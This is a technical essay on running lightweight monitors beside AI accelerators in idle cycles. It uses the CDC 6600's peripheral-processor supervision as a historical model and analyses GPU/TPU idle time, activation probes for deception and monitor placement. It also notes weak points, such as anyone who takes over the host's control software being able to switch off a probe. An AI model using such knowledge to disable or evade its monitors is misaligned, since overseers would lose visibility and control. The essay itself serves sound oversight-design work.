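# Running a separate monitor beside an AI accelerator: idle cycles and the example of the CDC 6600

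## The question and the parts of an accelerator

A monitor, or watchdog, is a program or device that observes another computation and records what happens, raises a warning or stops it. One proposal for AI systems is to run a small, simple monitor beside a learned model, working only when the accelerator would otherwise be idle, so that it takes almost no computing time from the model. The monitor might repeat some arithmetic to catch a faulty circuit, compute a score from the model's internal numbers, or keep a log that the model's own software cannot alter.

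The precedent is Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600, a supercomputer from 1964. Ten small "peripheral processors" handled its input, output and supervision, so the fast central processor could keep computing.

AI chips look like good candidates for the same arrangement. They do one kind of arithmetic extremely fast, they are too expensive for anyone to want them slowed down, and during some kinds of work their arithmetic circuits spend most of the time waiting for data. But having idle time on the chip and putting a small processor next to it are separate ideas that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them takes some knowledge of what is inside the hardware.

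### Inside the chip and around it

An accelerator is a chip for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The two best-known kinds are GPUs (graphics processing units, now a misleading name for the data-centre versions) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Patel and Singh (2026) cite an estimate in their review, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators.

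*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in multiplying matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory. The main part of the core is a square grid of small circuits. Each one multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes the result to its neighbour. In recent versions the grid is 256 by 256, or about 65,000 circuits, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. The core also has a vector unit for more general calculation and a scalar unit for control flow and memory addresses.

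How To Scale Your Model describes a TPU in which one scalar core directs four matrix grids and 2,048 vector circuits. This design is efficient when every circuit does the same thing at once, but awkward when the next step depends on the data. A monitor written as an ordinary program with many conditional branches would therefore probably be a poor match for the fast part of the chip. A monitor that consists of a small matrix multiplication would fit much better.

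GPUs spread the work over many semi-independent blocks instead. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, from 2026, has 224 of them, each with its own circuits for matrix multiplication. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak speed as 50 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, holds up to 288 gigabytes and delivers up to 22 terabytes per second. At these speeds, the chip can perform about 2,300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte fetched leaves some of the arithmetic circuits idle.

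Large models do not fit on one chip, so accelerators also have fast links to each other. In NVIDIA's rack-scale system, 72 Rubin GPUs exchange data at 3.6 terabytes per second each. Neighbouring TPUs also have direct links, and this traffic does not pass through any ordinary computer. This makes monitoring harder, because a device attached to one chip, or to the computer that manages it, may have access to only part of what the model is doing.

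That managing computer is the host. It has a conventional processor (a CPU), starts the jobs, streams data into the accelerator's input queue and collects the results from an output queue. The connection between host and accelerator is much slower than the accelerator's own memory. On the TPU v4 it carries 16 gigabytes per second each way, against about 1,200 for the memory. NVIDIA's link between the Rubin GPU and its host CPU is much faster, at 1.8 terabytes per second counting both directions, but that is still about a twelfth of the speed of the GPU's memory. A monitor outside the chip therefore can't copy out everything that passes through the chip.

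### Training, prompts and tokens

How busy these parts are depends on the job. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. On a single GPU, training typically takes three steps, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*. A forward pass runs examples through the model, a backward pass works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an update adjusts the weights. Inference uses the finished model and needs only the forward pass, run on whatever users send. The two jobs differ enough that Google announced a separate chip for each in Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

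Inference with a language model has two phases. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first phase, called prefill, it processes the user's prompt. It can process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. Each weight loaded from memory is used for many tokens at once, so the matrix circuits stay busy and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs.

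The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip can't generate the tokens of a single conversation in parallel. According to Patel and Singh, the chip loads large matrices of weights, uses them once for a single token, and has to load them again for the next, which leaves the arithmetic units idle. Decode is memory-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by the speed of memory rather than of arithmetic.

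A worked example in How To Scale Your Model shows how large the gap can be. A model with 200 billion weights of two bytes each is spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. Each chip has to fetch 12.5 gigabytes for every new token, which takes about 10 milliseconds, so no token can be produced faster than that. The arithmetic for one token requires two operations per weight. At the chips' peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second each, this takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond, and the matrix circuits are idle for the remaining 99.5% of the time.

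This idle time makes the proposal attractive, but the example is extreme because it has a single user. Operators normally serve many conversations in one batch, so the chip uses each weight in more calculations every time it fetches it from memory, and there is less idle time.

Other parts of the chip can be busy while the arithmetic units are idle. During decode, the memory connection runs at full capacity, and the memory itself may be full. It holds the weights and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, which the model reads again at every step. For the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3, Patel and Singh calculate that the weights take 140 gigabytes and the cache for one conversation of 128,000 tokens takes another 43. *GAUSS* (2026), a simulator of inference systems, treats memory capacity, rather than computing power, as the limit on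 how many requests can share an accelerator. A monitor that needs only arithmetic can therefore use the idle units, but one that needs gigabytes of its own competes with paying users for memory.

The two phases can run on different hardware. NVIDIA pairs its Groq 3 LPX accelerator with Rubin GPUs in several configurations, one of which splits prompt processing and token production between different chips. In such a system, one chip may have plenty of spare arithmetic capacity while another has little.

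### Activations

Most of a neural network's work consists of layers, and most of a layer is one matrix multiplication. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, write it as

$$C = A \cdot B$$

where $B$ holds the layer's weights and $A$ holds its inputs, which are usually the output of the layer before. After a further simple operation, $C$ becomes the input of the next layer. The numbers in $A$ and $C$ are activations: the intermediate results that a network computes while it processes one particular input.

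For a monitor, weights and activations differ mostly in when they can be read. During inference, the weights stay the same from one request to the next, so anyone with access can inspect them at any time. Activations are created during the computation and soon disappear. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library for reading activations in live systems. For some models, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, overwrites the relevant numbers in place, so the library has to work out the value it needs before that happens.

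Activations are worth monitoring because they carry information that the model's text may not. Researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input and output a score, to detect signs of deception or harmful intent, sometimes before the model has produced any objectionable words. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that a probe can need much less computation than a second language model that reads the first one's output, because the first model has to compute its activations anyway. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of a few thousand activations by a fixed number and adds up the products, which is a tiny fraction of the billions of multiplications needed to produce each token.

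Batching makes it harder to find the right activations. One pass through the model mixes rows of numbers from many users' requests, and the order changes from step to step. Khatri's library therefore has to rebuild the list of which row belongs to which request and token at every step. Without this list, a monitor that could read every byte of the accelerator's memory still couldn't tell which request or token a row came from.

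### Three places for a monitor

A monitor can run on the same arithmetic units as the model, in the slots the model leaves empty. Kosaian and Rashmi did this for the modest task of catching wrong results from faulty circuits. On layers where the arithmetic units wait for memory, they check each small piece of the multiplication separately, without extra trips to memory, which is already the bottleneck. Their monitor is a few extra instructions inside the main program rather than a separate program.

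A second place to run a monitor is an embedded controller, a small processor inside the accelerator chip that manages it and does not run the model. RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025) puts the number at between 10 and 40 in a typical NVIDIA chipset, for jobs such as power management and security. One of them, the GPU System Processor, can access everything in the GPU. This makes it very well placed to run a monitor, although it may be too slow to keep up with the hardware.

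The third is a separate device beside the accelerator. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 is a network card with a 64-core processor and its own memory, and it runs security and management services independently of the AI computation. In its agent-safety design, NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, the monitoring software on this card, as an "independent watchdog" in separate hardware. Sentry inspects the messages between an AI agent and the model that drives it, and NVIDIA (2026) later explains that it also examines the memory of the machine on which the agent runs. It therefore monitors messages and running programs, not activations. NVIDIA also states that security work on BlueField does not compete with AI workloads. That is believable for processor time, since the card has its own cores, but the claim would need measurements for shared memory and links.

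The host CPU is a borderline case. It is outside the accelerator, but Khatri's library uses it much as proposed. The library copies selected activations to the host, where a probe can process them from a queue while the model keeps running. If the probe falls behind, the library by default drops the oldest data rather than delaying the model. However, the host also runs the software that controls the model, so anyone who takes over that software can probably switch off the probe too.

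Only a monitor on the model's own arithmetic units uses idle cycles in the strict sense. It sits right next to the data but can work only when the main computation leaves room. An embedded controller or a separate card has dedicated hardware, so it can keep running however busy the accelerator is, but it has difficulty getting the data. The CDC 6600 belongs with these two, because its peripheral processors were there to reduce interruptions to the central processor, not to use its idle cycles. The proposal's wording (idle cycles) and its historical example (small processors on the side) therefore describe different designs.

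### Six conditions

Wherever the monitor sits, the proposal works only if six conditions all hold. The last can be looser if the monitor only keeps a log for later.

1. Spare capacity: the hardware has room for the monitor at the moments when the monitor is needed, and not just on average.
2. Little interference: using that room hardly slows the main computation.
3. Visibility: the monitor has access to something that matters, such as activations, results or messages.
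4. Competence: a program that small can tell from this material whether something is wrong.
5. Independence: the monitor keeps working when the main system fails or when someone tampers with it.
6. Timeliness: the verdict arrives while there is still time to act on it.

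## How the CDC 6600 separated supervision from computation

Control Data began the 6600 project in the summer of 1960 and delivered the first machine in October 1964. James Thornton, the engineer responsible for most of the detailed design, published an account of it that year in *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600* (Thornton, 1964). He explains that the company intended the machine both for very large scientific problems and for many smaller problems sharing it. Large problems obviously needed a fast central processor and a lot of memory. Thornton thought a less obvious requirement was to isolate the central processor's arithmetic from the work of running card readers, disks and printers.

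In the later book *Design of a Computer*, Thornton (1970) splits a typical job into eight tasks. The first starts the input device, the last sends the results to the output device, and only one of the eight is computation. Small processors can do the other seven efficiently if the tasks are independent, if the shared memory can carry all the traffic, and if starting a task takes much less time than running it. The last two conditions depend on the hardware, and the published figures for the 6600 are sufficient to check them.

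### One arithmetic unit for ten processors

Each of the ten peripheral processors had a private memory of 4,096 words of 12 bits, about six kilobytes. Each processor could add, subtract, shift, combine bits, branch and move data, but had no multiply instruction. Reading a word from memory took 1,000 nanoseconds, while the arithmetic on that word took only 100. Ten separate arithmetic units would therefore have been idle about nine tenths of the time. To save money and space, Control Data built one unit and had the ten processors take turns using it.

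The ten processors shared one set of adders and other working circuits, and took turns using them through a ring of registers that Thornton calls the barrel. The barrel had one position for each processor. Each position held 52 bits, including the address of the processor's next instruction and the number it was working on. Every 100 nanoseconds, the contents of each position moved one place along. The shared circuits were at a single position, called the slot, and a processor could do one step of an instruction while its registers were passing through. It then waited 900 nanoseconds for its next step.

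The wait was useful because the processor's memory was working in the meantime. When a program had to add a number from memory, the hardware sent out the number's address while the processor was still six places from the slot. The number had arrived by the time the processor got there, so the addition took one step. Fetching the instruction took another trip round the barrel, so the whole operation took two microseconds.

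Each of the ten peripheral processors got exactly one step per microsecond, however busy the others were, so a program in one couldn't slow down the rest by doing too much arithmetic. This is the machine's clearest example of filling idle cycles, but the cycles were those of the peripheral processors' own circuits and did not involve the central processor's arithmetic.

Much of the central processor's arithmetic hardware was also idle. It had ten functional units, including adders, multipliers and a divider, which could all work at once. According to Thornton's book, a typical program kept at least two or three of them busy. One of the book's examples computes $AX^2 + BX + C$ in 46 steps of 100 nanoseconds. It needs three multiplications of ten steps each, so the two multipliers are busy for about a third of the available time. Much of the delay comes from waiting for numbers from memory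 or from earlier calculations.

A supervisor couldn't use these idle arithmetic units while another program was running, because the central processor had only one stream of instructions and one set of 24 registers. A second program could use an idle multiplier only by replacing the first program completely. The spare-capacity condition therefore requires both idle circuits and a way for the monitor to send them work while the main computation continues.

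Any monitor in a peripheral processor also had to be very simple. The central processor could start an instruction every 100 nanoseconds and add two 60-bit integers in 300 nanoseconds. A peripheral processor took two microseconds to add one 12-bit number. It could keep track of which job was running and what that job had requested, but it was too slow to check the job's results by repeating the arithmetic.

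### Priorities in the central memory

The peripheral processors could also access the central memory, where the central processor kept its programs and data. Their use of this memory could interfere with the central processor's work.

In its largest version, the central memory held 131,072 words of 60 bits, spread over 32 banks. A bank was busy for 1,000 nanoseconds after accepting an address, but the other banks could accept addresses during that time. The memory as a whole therefore had an opening for a new address, called an address slot, every 100 nanoseconds. At one word per slot, it could transfer 600 million bits per second. Thornton puts the typical rate at about 250 million, so more than half of the slots were normally empty.

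A controller with the odd name of the "stunt box" decided which address went next. Hertzog (1971), in *CDL Description of the CDC 6600 Stunt Box*, lists the fixed order of priority:

1. addresses that a busy bank had already rejected
2. new addresses from the central processor
3. new addresses from the peripheral processors

Rejected addresses circulated through a small loop of registers called the hopper, which could hold three addresses. An address left the hopper if its bank was free. Otherwise it came round again after 300 nanoseconds, and the stunt box sent it out again ahead of everything else. In the worst case Thornton describes in his book, a run of requests for the same bank, one address has to wait two microseconds.

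Only one peripheral processor at a time could have a request waiting at the stunt box. The request normally got a slot only if no rejected address or central processor address needed it. Under this rule, the peripheral processors were helpers that used idle memory cycles, but Hertzog describes two exceptions to it.

The first prevented the central processor from locking out the peripheral processors. A fast program could fill the hopper with addresses waiting for busy banks, which left no room for a new one. If the hopper was full while a peripheral processor was waiting to read or write, the stunt box halted the central processor, let the peripheral address in and restarted the central processor. Hertzog doesn't discuss why the peripheral processors needed this protection, but one reason is probably that a disk keeps spinning whether or not the memory is ready, so a delay could lose data.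 The 6600's disk unit had a status code for lost data.

The other exception was the exchange jump, which a peripheral processor used to interrupt the central processor. During the jump, the central processor stopped, and so did all other peripheral traffic to the central memory. The stunt box accepted only the addresses that belonged to the exchange.

The peripheral processors had the lowest priority for memory, but their access was guaranteed. When there was no other way to provide it, the machine stopped its most expensive part, so the peripheral processors did not depend entirely on idle memory cycles. A monitor with a deadline needs a similar guarantee, because if it can run only when the hardware is otherwise idle, it may get no time when the main computation is busiest.

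### The 2% figure

Thornton reports that the peripheral processors caused "at most about 2% interference" at the central memory's address control. The paper's other numbers show that this can't be the share of the memory's capacity that the processors used, so it doesn't measure the overhead of the whole arrangement.

A peripheral processor handled at most one 12-bit word per microsecond, and five of those made one 60-bit word of central memory. With all ten working at full speed, the number of central memory words per microsecond was

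$$\frac{10 \times 12}{60} = 2$$

The peripheral processors reached the central memory through two networks, one for reading and one for writing. Each network could carry five 12-bit words per microsecond, which made up one 60-bit word of central memory. Together, the peripheral processors could therefore use at most two of the memory's ten address slots per microsecond, or 20%.

The usual load was lower. Thornton gives a maximum burst rate of 120 million bits per second for input and output, and says a practical operating system could sustain about 50 million. At that rate, the peripheral processors transferred about 0.83 words per microsecond and used about 8% of the slots, which is still four times the 2% in the paper.

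The paper doesn't derive its 2% figure, and neither do the book's chapters on central storage and the peripheral processors. The figure must measure something other than the share of slots, most likely delay to the central processor. A peripheral processor that takes an empty slot delays the central processor only if the central processor needs the same bank during the next 1,000 nanoseconds, because its address then has to go round the hopper.

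If the central processor's addresses are spread randomly over the 32 banks, its delays can be roughly estimated. At the sustained rate, the peripheral processors keep an average of 0.83 banks busy, so about 2.6% of the central processor's requests go to a bank they are using. At the full burst rate, about 6% do. There is no evidence that Thornton calculated the figure this way, and 6% doesn't fit well with "at most". Still, the estimate shows how peripheral processors could use 8% of the memory's capacity while delaying only a few percent of the main computation's requests.

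Thornton's book advises programmers in an appendix that memory conflicts lengthen branch, load and store instructions by less than 10% on average. This figure seems to cover all conflicts, including those between the central processor's own requests, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2%.

Averages also do not show what happened when the main computation had no memory capacity to spare. Control Data sold an optional second memory, Extended Core Storage, which was larger and slower. The central processor could copy blocks between it and the central memory at one word every 100 nanoseconds, which used every address slot. Peripheral requests could interrupt a transfer only between groups of eight words, and each interruption added a short delay for restarting. An exchange jump was more disruptive because it aborted the transfer, and the program later had to start the whole block again.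 The same small request therefore caused more delay when the central processor was already using the memory at full speed, as an accelerator does during decode.

### Supervision in processor 0

The peripheral processors handled more than input and output. According to Thornton, the executive control of the system was always in one of them. Apart from the shared memory, they had just two connections to the central processor. One let a peripheral processor read the program address, which showed how far the central processor had got in its program. The other was the exchange jump.

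An exchange jump replaced the program in the central processor with another. Beforehand, the supervisor prepared a 16-word block in central memory containing the register contents, starting address and memory limits the new program needed.

1. The central processor issued the instructions left in its current instruction word and finished all the ones it had started.
2. The hardware swapped the contents of the central processor's registers with the 16-word block.
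3. The central processor continued from the new program's address.

The block now held the complete state of the old program, so another exchange jump could resume it later. The swap and restart took just over two microseconds, and the whole interruption took three to five microseconds on average. Switching programs a thousand times a second would have used 0.3% to 0.5% of the central processor's time. The interrupted program didn't have to cooperate and couldn't prevent the exchange.

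The exchange jump was also the only way for a peripheral processor to access the central processor's registers. It copied their contents into central memory, where the peripheral processor could read them, but this stopped the computation for a few microseconds. The peripheral processor could read all of central memory and the program address without interrupting the computation, but the address showed only the current position in the program, not what the program was calculating.

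During the machine's development, Control Data also wrote an experimental operating system at its Chippewa Laboratory. The system's monitor program, MTR, ran in peripheral processor 0. According to Thornton's book, a program in the central processor had no instructions for reading a card or printing a line, so it requested a service by leaving a short message at a fixed address, the second word of its own memory area. The message named the service, such as CIO for input and output, and pointed to the details.

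MTR scanned these locations continually. When it found a message, it chose a free peripheral processor and wrote an order in the part of central memory reserved for that processor. The processor, which had been checking that part of memory in an idle loop, loaded the right program and began work. MTR then cleared the original message to show that the service had started.

Meanwhile, the program in the central processor could continue. When it was reading a file, for example, a peripheral processor added data to a circular buffer in memory while the program removed it. Two pointers marked how far each had got, so neither had to interrupt the other. If the program ran out of data, it could give up the central processor until more arrived. Up to seven jobs could be in memory at once, and an exchange jump kept the central processor computing by switching it to another job that was ready to run.

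MTR also allocated disk space, data channels and equipment. For each job, the system kept a record with error codes for conditions such as exceeding the time limit, making an arithmetic error, using too many disk tracks or being stopped by the operator. A very small program can handle these conditions because each can be detected from a count or a signal. MTR's supervision consisted of scheduling jobs and giving them resources. It did not check for wrongdoing, and it could not determine whether a job's results were correct or what the user wanted them for.

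Hardware, rather than MTR, kept jobs on the CDC 6600 from reading or overwriting each other's memory. The operating system gave every job a region of central memory, and the stunt box compared each address from the central processor with the length of that region. The peripheral processors had no such limits, and Hertzog notes that each of them could read and write anywhere in central memory.

This protected the monitor well from the programs it supervised. MTR's code was in a private memory that the central processor couldn't address, and its tables were in a part of central memory outside every job's region. Thornton's paper lists protection of critical control operations as one effect of the separate memories. The supervisor also started before the central processor. An operator set a program of up to twelve words on a panel of switches, processor 0 ran it and loaded the other nine processors,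 and the central processor remained stopped until an exchange jump started it.

The 6600 had much less protection in the other direction. A mistake in any peripheral program could damage any job, or the tables that MTR relied on. The 6600 did well on the independence condition, but it did so by giving its ten small peripheral processors unrestricted access to central memory.

### The monitor's return to the central processor

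Some supervision ran in the central processor from the beginning. When the Chippewa system moved a job within memory, the central processor ran the program that moved it, probably because it was faster. A peripheral processor took five microseconds to read each word and another five to write it back, so moving 50,000 words would have taken half a second. According to Thornton's book, an idle central processor could also fetch its own next job, as long as this required no input or output. This used the fast processor's idle cycles for supervision, but only when it had no job to run.

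The book also describes a hardware option that let the central processor start an exchange jump itself and gave it a "monitor" state for running supervisory programs. The peripheral processors got a conditional exchange jump, which had no effect if the central processor was already in the monitor state, so a peripheral program had to keep trying until the jump succeeded. Thornton considered the option especially useful for the related CDC 6500, because it let that machine's two slower central processors interrupt each other.

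By 1979, it was standard to divide the monitor between a peripheral processor and the central processor. Control Data Corporation's *NOS Version 1 Internal Maintenance Specification* (1978), revised in August 1979, documents a later operating system for the 6000 series and its successors. MTR still ran in peripheral processor 0 and had general control of the system. A second monitor, CPUMTR, ran in the central processor and scheduled its time. The manual explains that the central processor ran the system work it could do more efficiently.

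The new arrangement also reduced waiting. On machines with the exchange option, a program could call CPUMTR directly, whereas without the option it had to leave its message and wait for MTR to find it and call CPUMTR. The same applied to routines in the peripheral processors.

According to the manual's tables, MTR handled 22 kinds of request from peripheral processors and CPUMTR handled 31. MTR still reserved channels and equipment, changed priorities and handled requests for more memory. CPUMTR's work included stopping jobs, updating accounts, managing the tables of disk space and clearing memory. It also assigned tasks to the peripheral processors, which MTR had done in the Chippewa system. MTR made the decision to move a job in memory, and CPUMTR carried it out.

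These counts don't show how much time each monitor used, but some of CPUMTR's work was clearly substantial. Removing a section from the middle of a file's chain of disk tracks could take so long that CPUMTR did it as a separate activity, which peripheral processors could interrupt. Unlike a monitor that runs in idle cycles, this activity made users' programs wait, because it had the highest central processor priority available.

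At least one request stayed with MTR because of timing. When a disk or tape routine needed to resume a waiting job, it could leave the request for MTR and carry on immediately, without waiting for an exchange jump. According to the manual, waiting for CPUMTR could make a disk routine miss a revolution, which took about 50 milliseconds on the disk unit in Thornton's book. CPUMTR could do more work per second, but MTR was better for routines with deadlines because it was always scanning for messages.

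NOS also had a few features closer to a watchdog. If a peripheral processor made an illegal request, such as one for a channel that didn't exist, the monitor handling it left that processor hung, displayed a message and recorded the date and time. An operator at the console could make the monitors process one request at a time, for the whole system or for a single job. NOS kept a system log, an accounting log and an error log, and peripheral routines sent their entries through MTR. These features helped people find faults and charge for computer time, but the checks applied only to errors with a simple definition.

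Control Data's next large scientific machine, the CDC 7600 of the late 1960s, restricted the peripheral processors further. Each could reportedly use only two buffers in central memory, one for input and one for output, which the hardware assigned to it. It couldn't read the rest of the memory or the central processor's program address, so the operating system had to run in the central processor. A faulty peripheral program could do much less damage than on the 6600, but a monitor running on a peripheral processor could have read only the data passing through its own buffers.

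## Where an AI accelerator has idle cycles

The CDC 6600's stunt box could give unused memory slots to the peripheral processors because every request passed through it and a new slot came up every 100 nanoseconds. Accelerators often have a larger share of unused capacity than the 6600's memory did, but the idle periods vary widely in length. Whether a monitor can use an idle period depends largely on its length, because a program needs time to start, do useful work and release the hardware.

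| Kind of idleness | Typical length | What could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stall: arithmetic units wait for data in the middle of a calculation | under a microsecond | extra instructions in the model's own program, or a second program already running on the chip |
| Wait for another chip | microseconds to tens of milliseconds, sometimes longer in training | short pieces of work prepared in advance |
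| Program gap: a loaded program has nothing for the chip to do | half a millisecond to several minutes | a background program that can stop quickly |
| Empty machine: no program is loaded | minutes or longer | any ordinary job |

### Memory stalls

Memory stalls are the reason decode looks so wasteful. The roofline bound, a standard estimate of the fastest a program could possibly run, gives the amount of arithmetic capacity they leave free. Suppose a calculation takes $F$ operations and moves $Q$ bytes, on a chip with a peak speed of $P$ operations per second and a memory bandwidth of $W$ bytes per second. Its running time $T$ is then

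$$T \ge \max\left(\frac{F}{P},\ \frac{Q}{W}\right)$$

The bound takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can calculate and fetch data simultaneously. The ratio $F/Q$ is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. The ratio $P/W$ is the intensity at which the chip is in balance. A calculation with a lower intensity is memory-bound, and the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity that it can use is at most

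$$\frac{F/Q}{P/W}$$

Kosaian and Rashmi compared the two ratios layer by layer and found that a single network can have layers on both sides of the balance point. Spare arithmetic capacity can therefore be available during some layers and not others within one pass through the model.

Producing a token takes two operations per weight, so producing one token for each of $b$ requests takes $2b$ operations per weight. If each weight takes two bytes and there is no other memory traffic, the arithmetic intensity is $2b/2 = b$ operations per byte.

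The specification sheet for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack lists each Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The chip must therefore do about 208 operations per byte of memory traffic to use its full arithmetic capacity, and a batch of 32 requests can use at most 15% of that capacity. NVIDIA has elsewhere given the bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, which would raise the limit to 18%.

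Smaller number formats don't reduce the idle capacity. Four-bit weights quadruple the intensity, but Rubin can perform 35 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, almost nine times its 16-bit speed, so the same batch can use only about 7% of that speed. (NVIDIA's figure of 50 quadrillion is a "sparse" specification, which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications.) For the TPU 8i, Google's 2026 inference chip, the speeds in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) work out to about 11%.

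The real share can be lower still, because the chip also has to read each conversation's key-value cache, and conversations in a batch can't share those reads as they share reads of the weights. For the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3 model, the caches for four conversations of 128,000 tokens each take up more memory than the weights. Mixture-of-experts models can lower the share further because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, so each expert's weights serve only part of the batch.

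*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured GPUs running large batches and found that arithmetic use stayed below 20% for most of each decode step while memory reads stayed high. GPU measurements in *SLIM* (2026) showed the memory connection close to its limit at a batch size of 256, with the matrix circuits far below theirs. *LIMINAL* (2025), a model of decode performance, estimates arithmetic use at 1% or less for small batches, but predicts that arithmetic becomes the limit in a few cases with large batches and short conversations.

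Ordinary scheduling can't use most of this idle arithmetic capacity, because each stall ends in less than a microsecond. In *Hummingbird*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed the kernels (routines launched on the GPU) of an 8-billion-weight model, and the shortest took about 5 microseconds. A monitor must therefore be part of the model's own kernels or already be running beside them on the chip, so that the hardware can switch between the monitor's work and the model's.

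In *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning*, Balmau, Banka and colleagues (2026) measured how much GPU capacity a second program could use while the GPUs served a model. They served three mixture-of-experts models on four NVIDIA A100 GPUs and ran a throttled matrix multiplication at the same time. At the lightest load, the multiplication could use 35% to 74% of a GPU during decode without measurably slowing the model. At the highest load, with about four times as many requests, it could use only 3% to 11%, probably partly because the GPUs spent more of their time on prefill, which also needs the arithmetic units. These figures are more useful than the roofline bound for judging the proposal, because a monitor that checks every token has the most work to do when the GPUs have the least capacity to spare.

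### Waits for other chips

Training on many chips creates waits that are longer and easier to predict. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds one stage of the model, a group of consecutive layers, and passes its results to the next chip. The training program splits each batch of examples into microbatches so that several stages can work at once. Even so, the last stage has nothing to do until the first microbatch reaches it, and the stages finish at different times. For $s$ stages and $m$ microbatches, *RPEG* (2026) gives the idle share under a common schedule as

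$$\frac{s-1}{m+s-1}$$

With 8 stages and 32 microbatches, 7 of 39 time slots are empty, or 18%. With only 8 microbatches, the share is 47%.

The formula assumes that all stages take equally long. In practice, some are slower and the others have to wait for them. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) puts the total idle share at up to 30% in current schedules. Some schedules fill the empty slots by reordering the training calculations, but this takes too much memory for large models.

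Engineers call these empty slots bubbles, and they suit a monitor well. The order of work is known before each training step begins, so the training program could include the monitor in its schedule. Some bubbles also fall between a chip's forward and backward passes, when the activations are usually still in memory because the backward pass needs them.

Chips also wait for each other during inference. Hu and colleagues measured waits of 0.15 to 1 millisecond when one stage of a 70-billion-weight model passed its results to the next, and up to 10 milliseconds when the chips running a 120-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model combined their results. Together with other short pauses, these waits took more than 24% of GPU time for both models.

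Waits are especially uneven in mixture-of-experts models, because the chips hold different experts and all have to wait for whichever chip received the most tokens. According to Balmau and colleagues, the waiting took 8% to 13% of prefill time even with the best available load balancing. In a test without load balancing, the wait was about 290 microseconds per layer for prompts of 8,000 tokens. During decode it was only 5 to 25 microseconds, too short for the 50-microsecond pieces of work that their scheduler handles.

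The busiest chip often changes from one layer to the next, so the average wait is almost useless for planning. In a simulation using recorded waits, a scheduler given the exact average wait at each layer could fill about 1% of the idle time. A scheduler that calculated each chip's wait from the number of tokens being sent to it could fill 43% to 45%.

### Gaps in a loaded program

An accelerator can also sit idle while a program occupies it. The shortest of these idle periods fall between decode steps, when the GPU sends the new tokens to the host and waits for details of the next batch. Hu and colleagues measured them at 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model. Longer ones occur when no requests arrive. In a published record of requests to GPT models, pauses of seconds to minutes made up as much as 23.6% of GPU time.

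Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, studied the longer gaps on a university cluster for 31 days in February and March 2026. They recorded power and activity every second on 756 NVIDIA GPUs of six types, including the recent B200. They count a GPU as "execution-idle" when a program is loaded but, for at least five seconds, arithmetic and memory activity stay below 5% and communication stays below one gigabyte per second.

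In jobs of two hours or more, GPUs with a program loaded were execution-idle 19.7% of the time, which accounted for 10.7% of their energy. (A table in the same paper gives 19.17% for the time.) The share of time was 12% to 13% for training and for inference on prepared batches, but 61% for services answering live requests.

A university's services may be less busy than commercial ones, so Lei and colleagues also replayed five public records of requests to commercial services. The idle share ranged from 14% for a chat service to 76% for a coding service. These figures include gaps shorter than five seconds, so they are not directly comparable with the 61%.

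The median execution-idle interval on the cluster lasted 9 seconds, and one in ten intervals lasted 44 seconds or more. A monitor could do a lot of work in that time. The operator is already paying for some of the power it would use. On one type of GPU, an execution-idle chip drew about 110 watts, compared with 35 watts when no program was loaded.

Power stays high because the chip's clocks keep running fast. Lei and colleagues suspect that manufacturers accept the waste so that the chip can respond immediately when work resumes, since changing the clock frequency can take up to half a second. That would justify fast clocks during a brief pause, but in one experiment the clocks and power were still high after 2,048 seconds. Lowering the clocks in software cut average power by 22% to 34% but raised the 95th-percentile response time, the time within which 95% of requests finish, by 29% to 160%.

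The model computes nothing during these gaps, so a monitor has no new activations to read and can only work through data it saved earlier. The loaded model also still takes up its usual memory. A monitor can use the gaps to examine logs or repeat suspicious calculations, but they usually come too late for it to stop an answer before the user sees it.

### Machines without a job

Lei and colleagues found that GPUs assigned to long jobs spent 24% of their time with no program loaded, for example while the host downloaded a large model. Operators of commercial services also buy enough hardware for peak demand, so some of it is unused the rest of the time. *DeltaServe* (2026) reports that, on average, 40% of a GPU is unused when it runs only inference.

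An ordinary job scheduler can start a monitor on a machine that is free for several minutes. The monitor then has plenty of computing power and memory, but the activations are on other machines, which have to send them over. It is therefore still an external monitor, with the same difficulty getting data as a monitor on a separate card.

### Noticing idleness in time

A monitor can use a gap only if it can detect that the gap has started. The standard way to do this is through NVML, NVIDIA's interface for reading a GPU's activity. *Nixie* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on consumer GPUs, NVML took roughly 600 milliseconds to report that a program had become idle, though data-centre GPUs may behave differently. With that delay, memory stalls, most waits for other chips and gaps between decode steps end long before the monitor can detect them. Only pauses between requests and periods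 when a machine has no work last long enough.

Nixie avoids NVML by intercepting the program's calls to the GPU. It treats the program as idle once 100 milliseconds have passed since the last call returned. This is six times faster than using NVML but still misses nearly all the short gaps.

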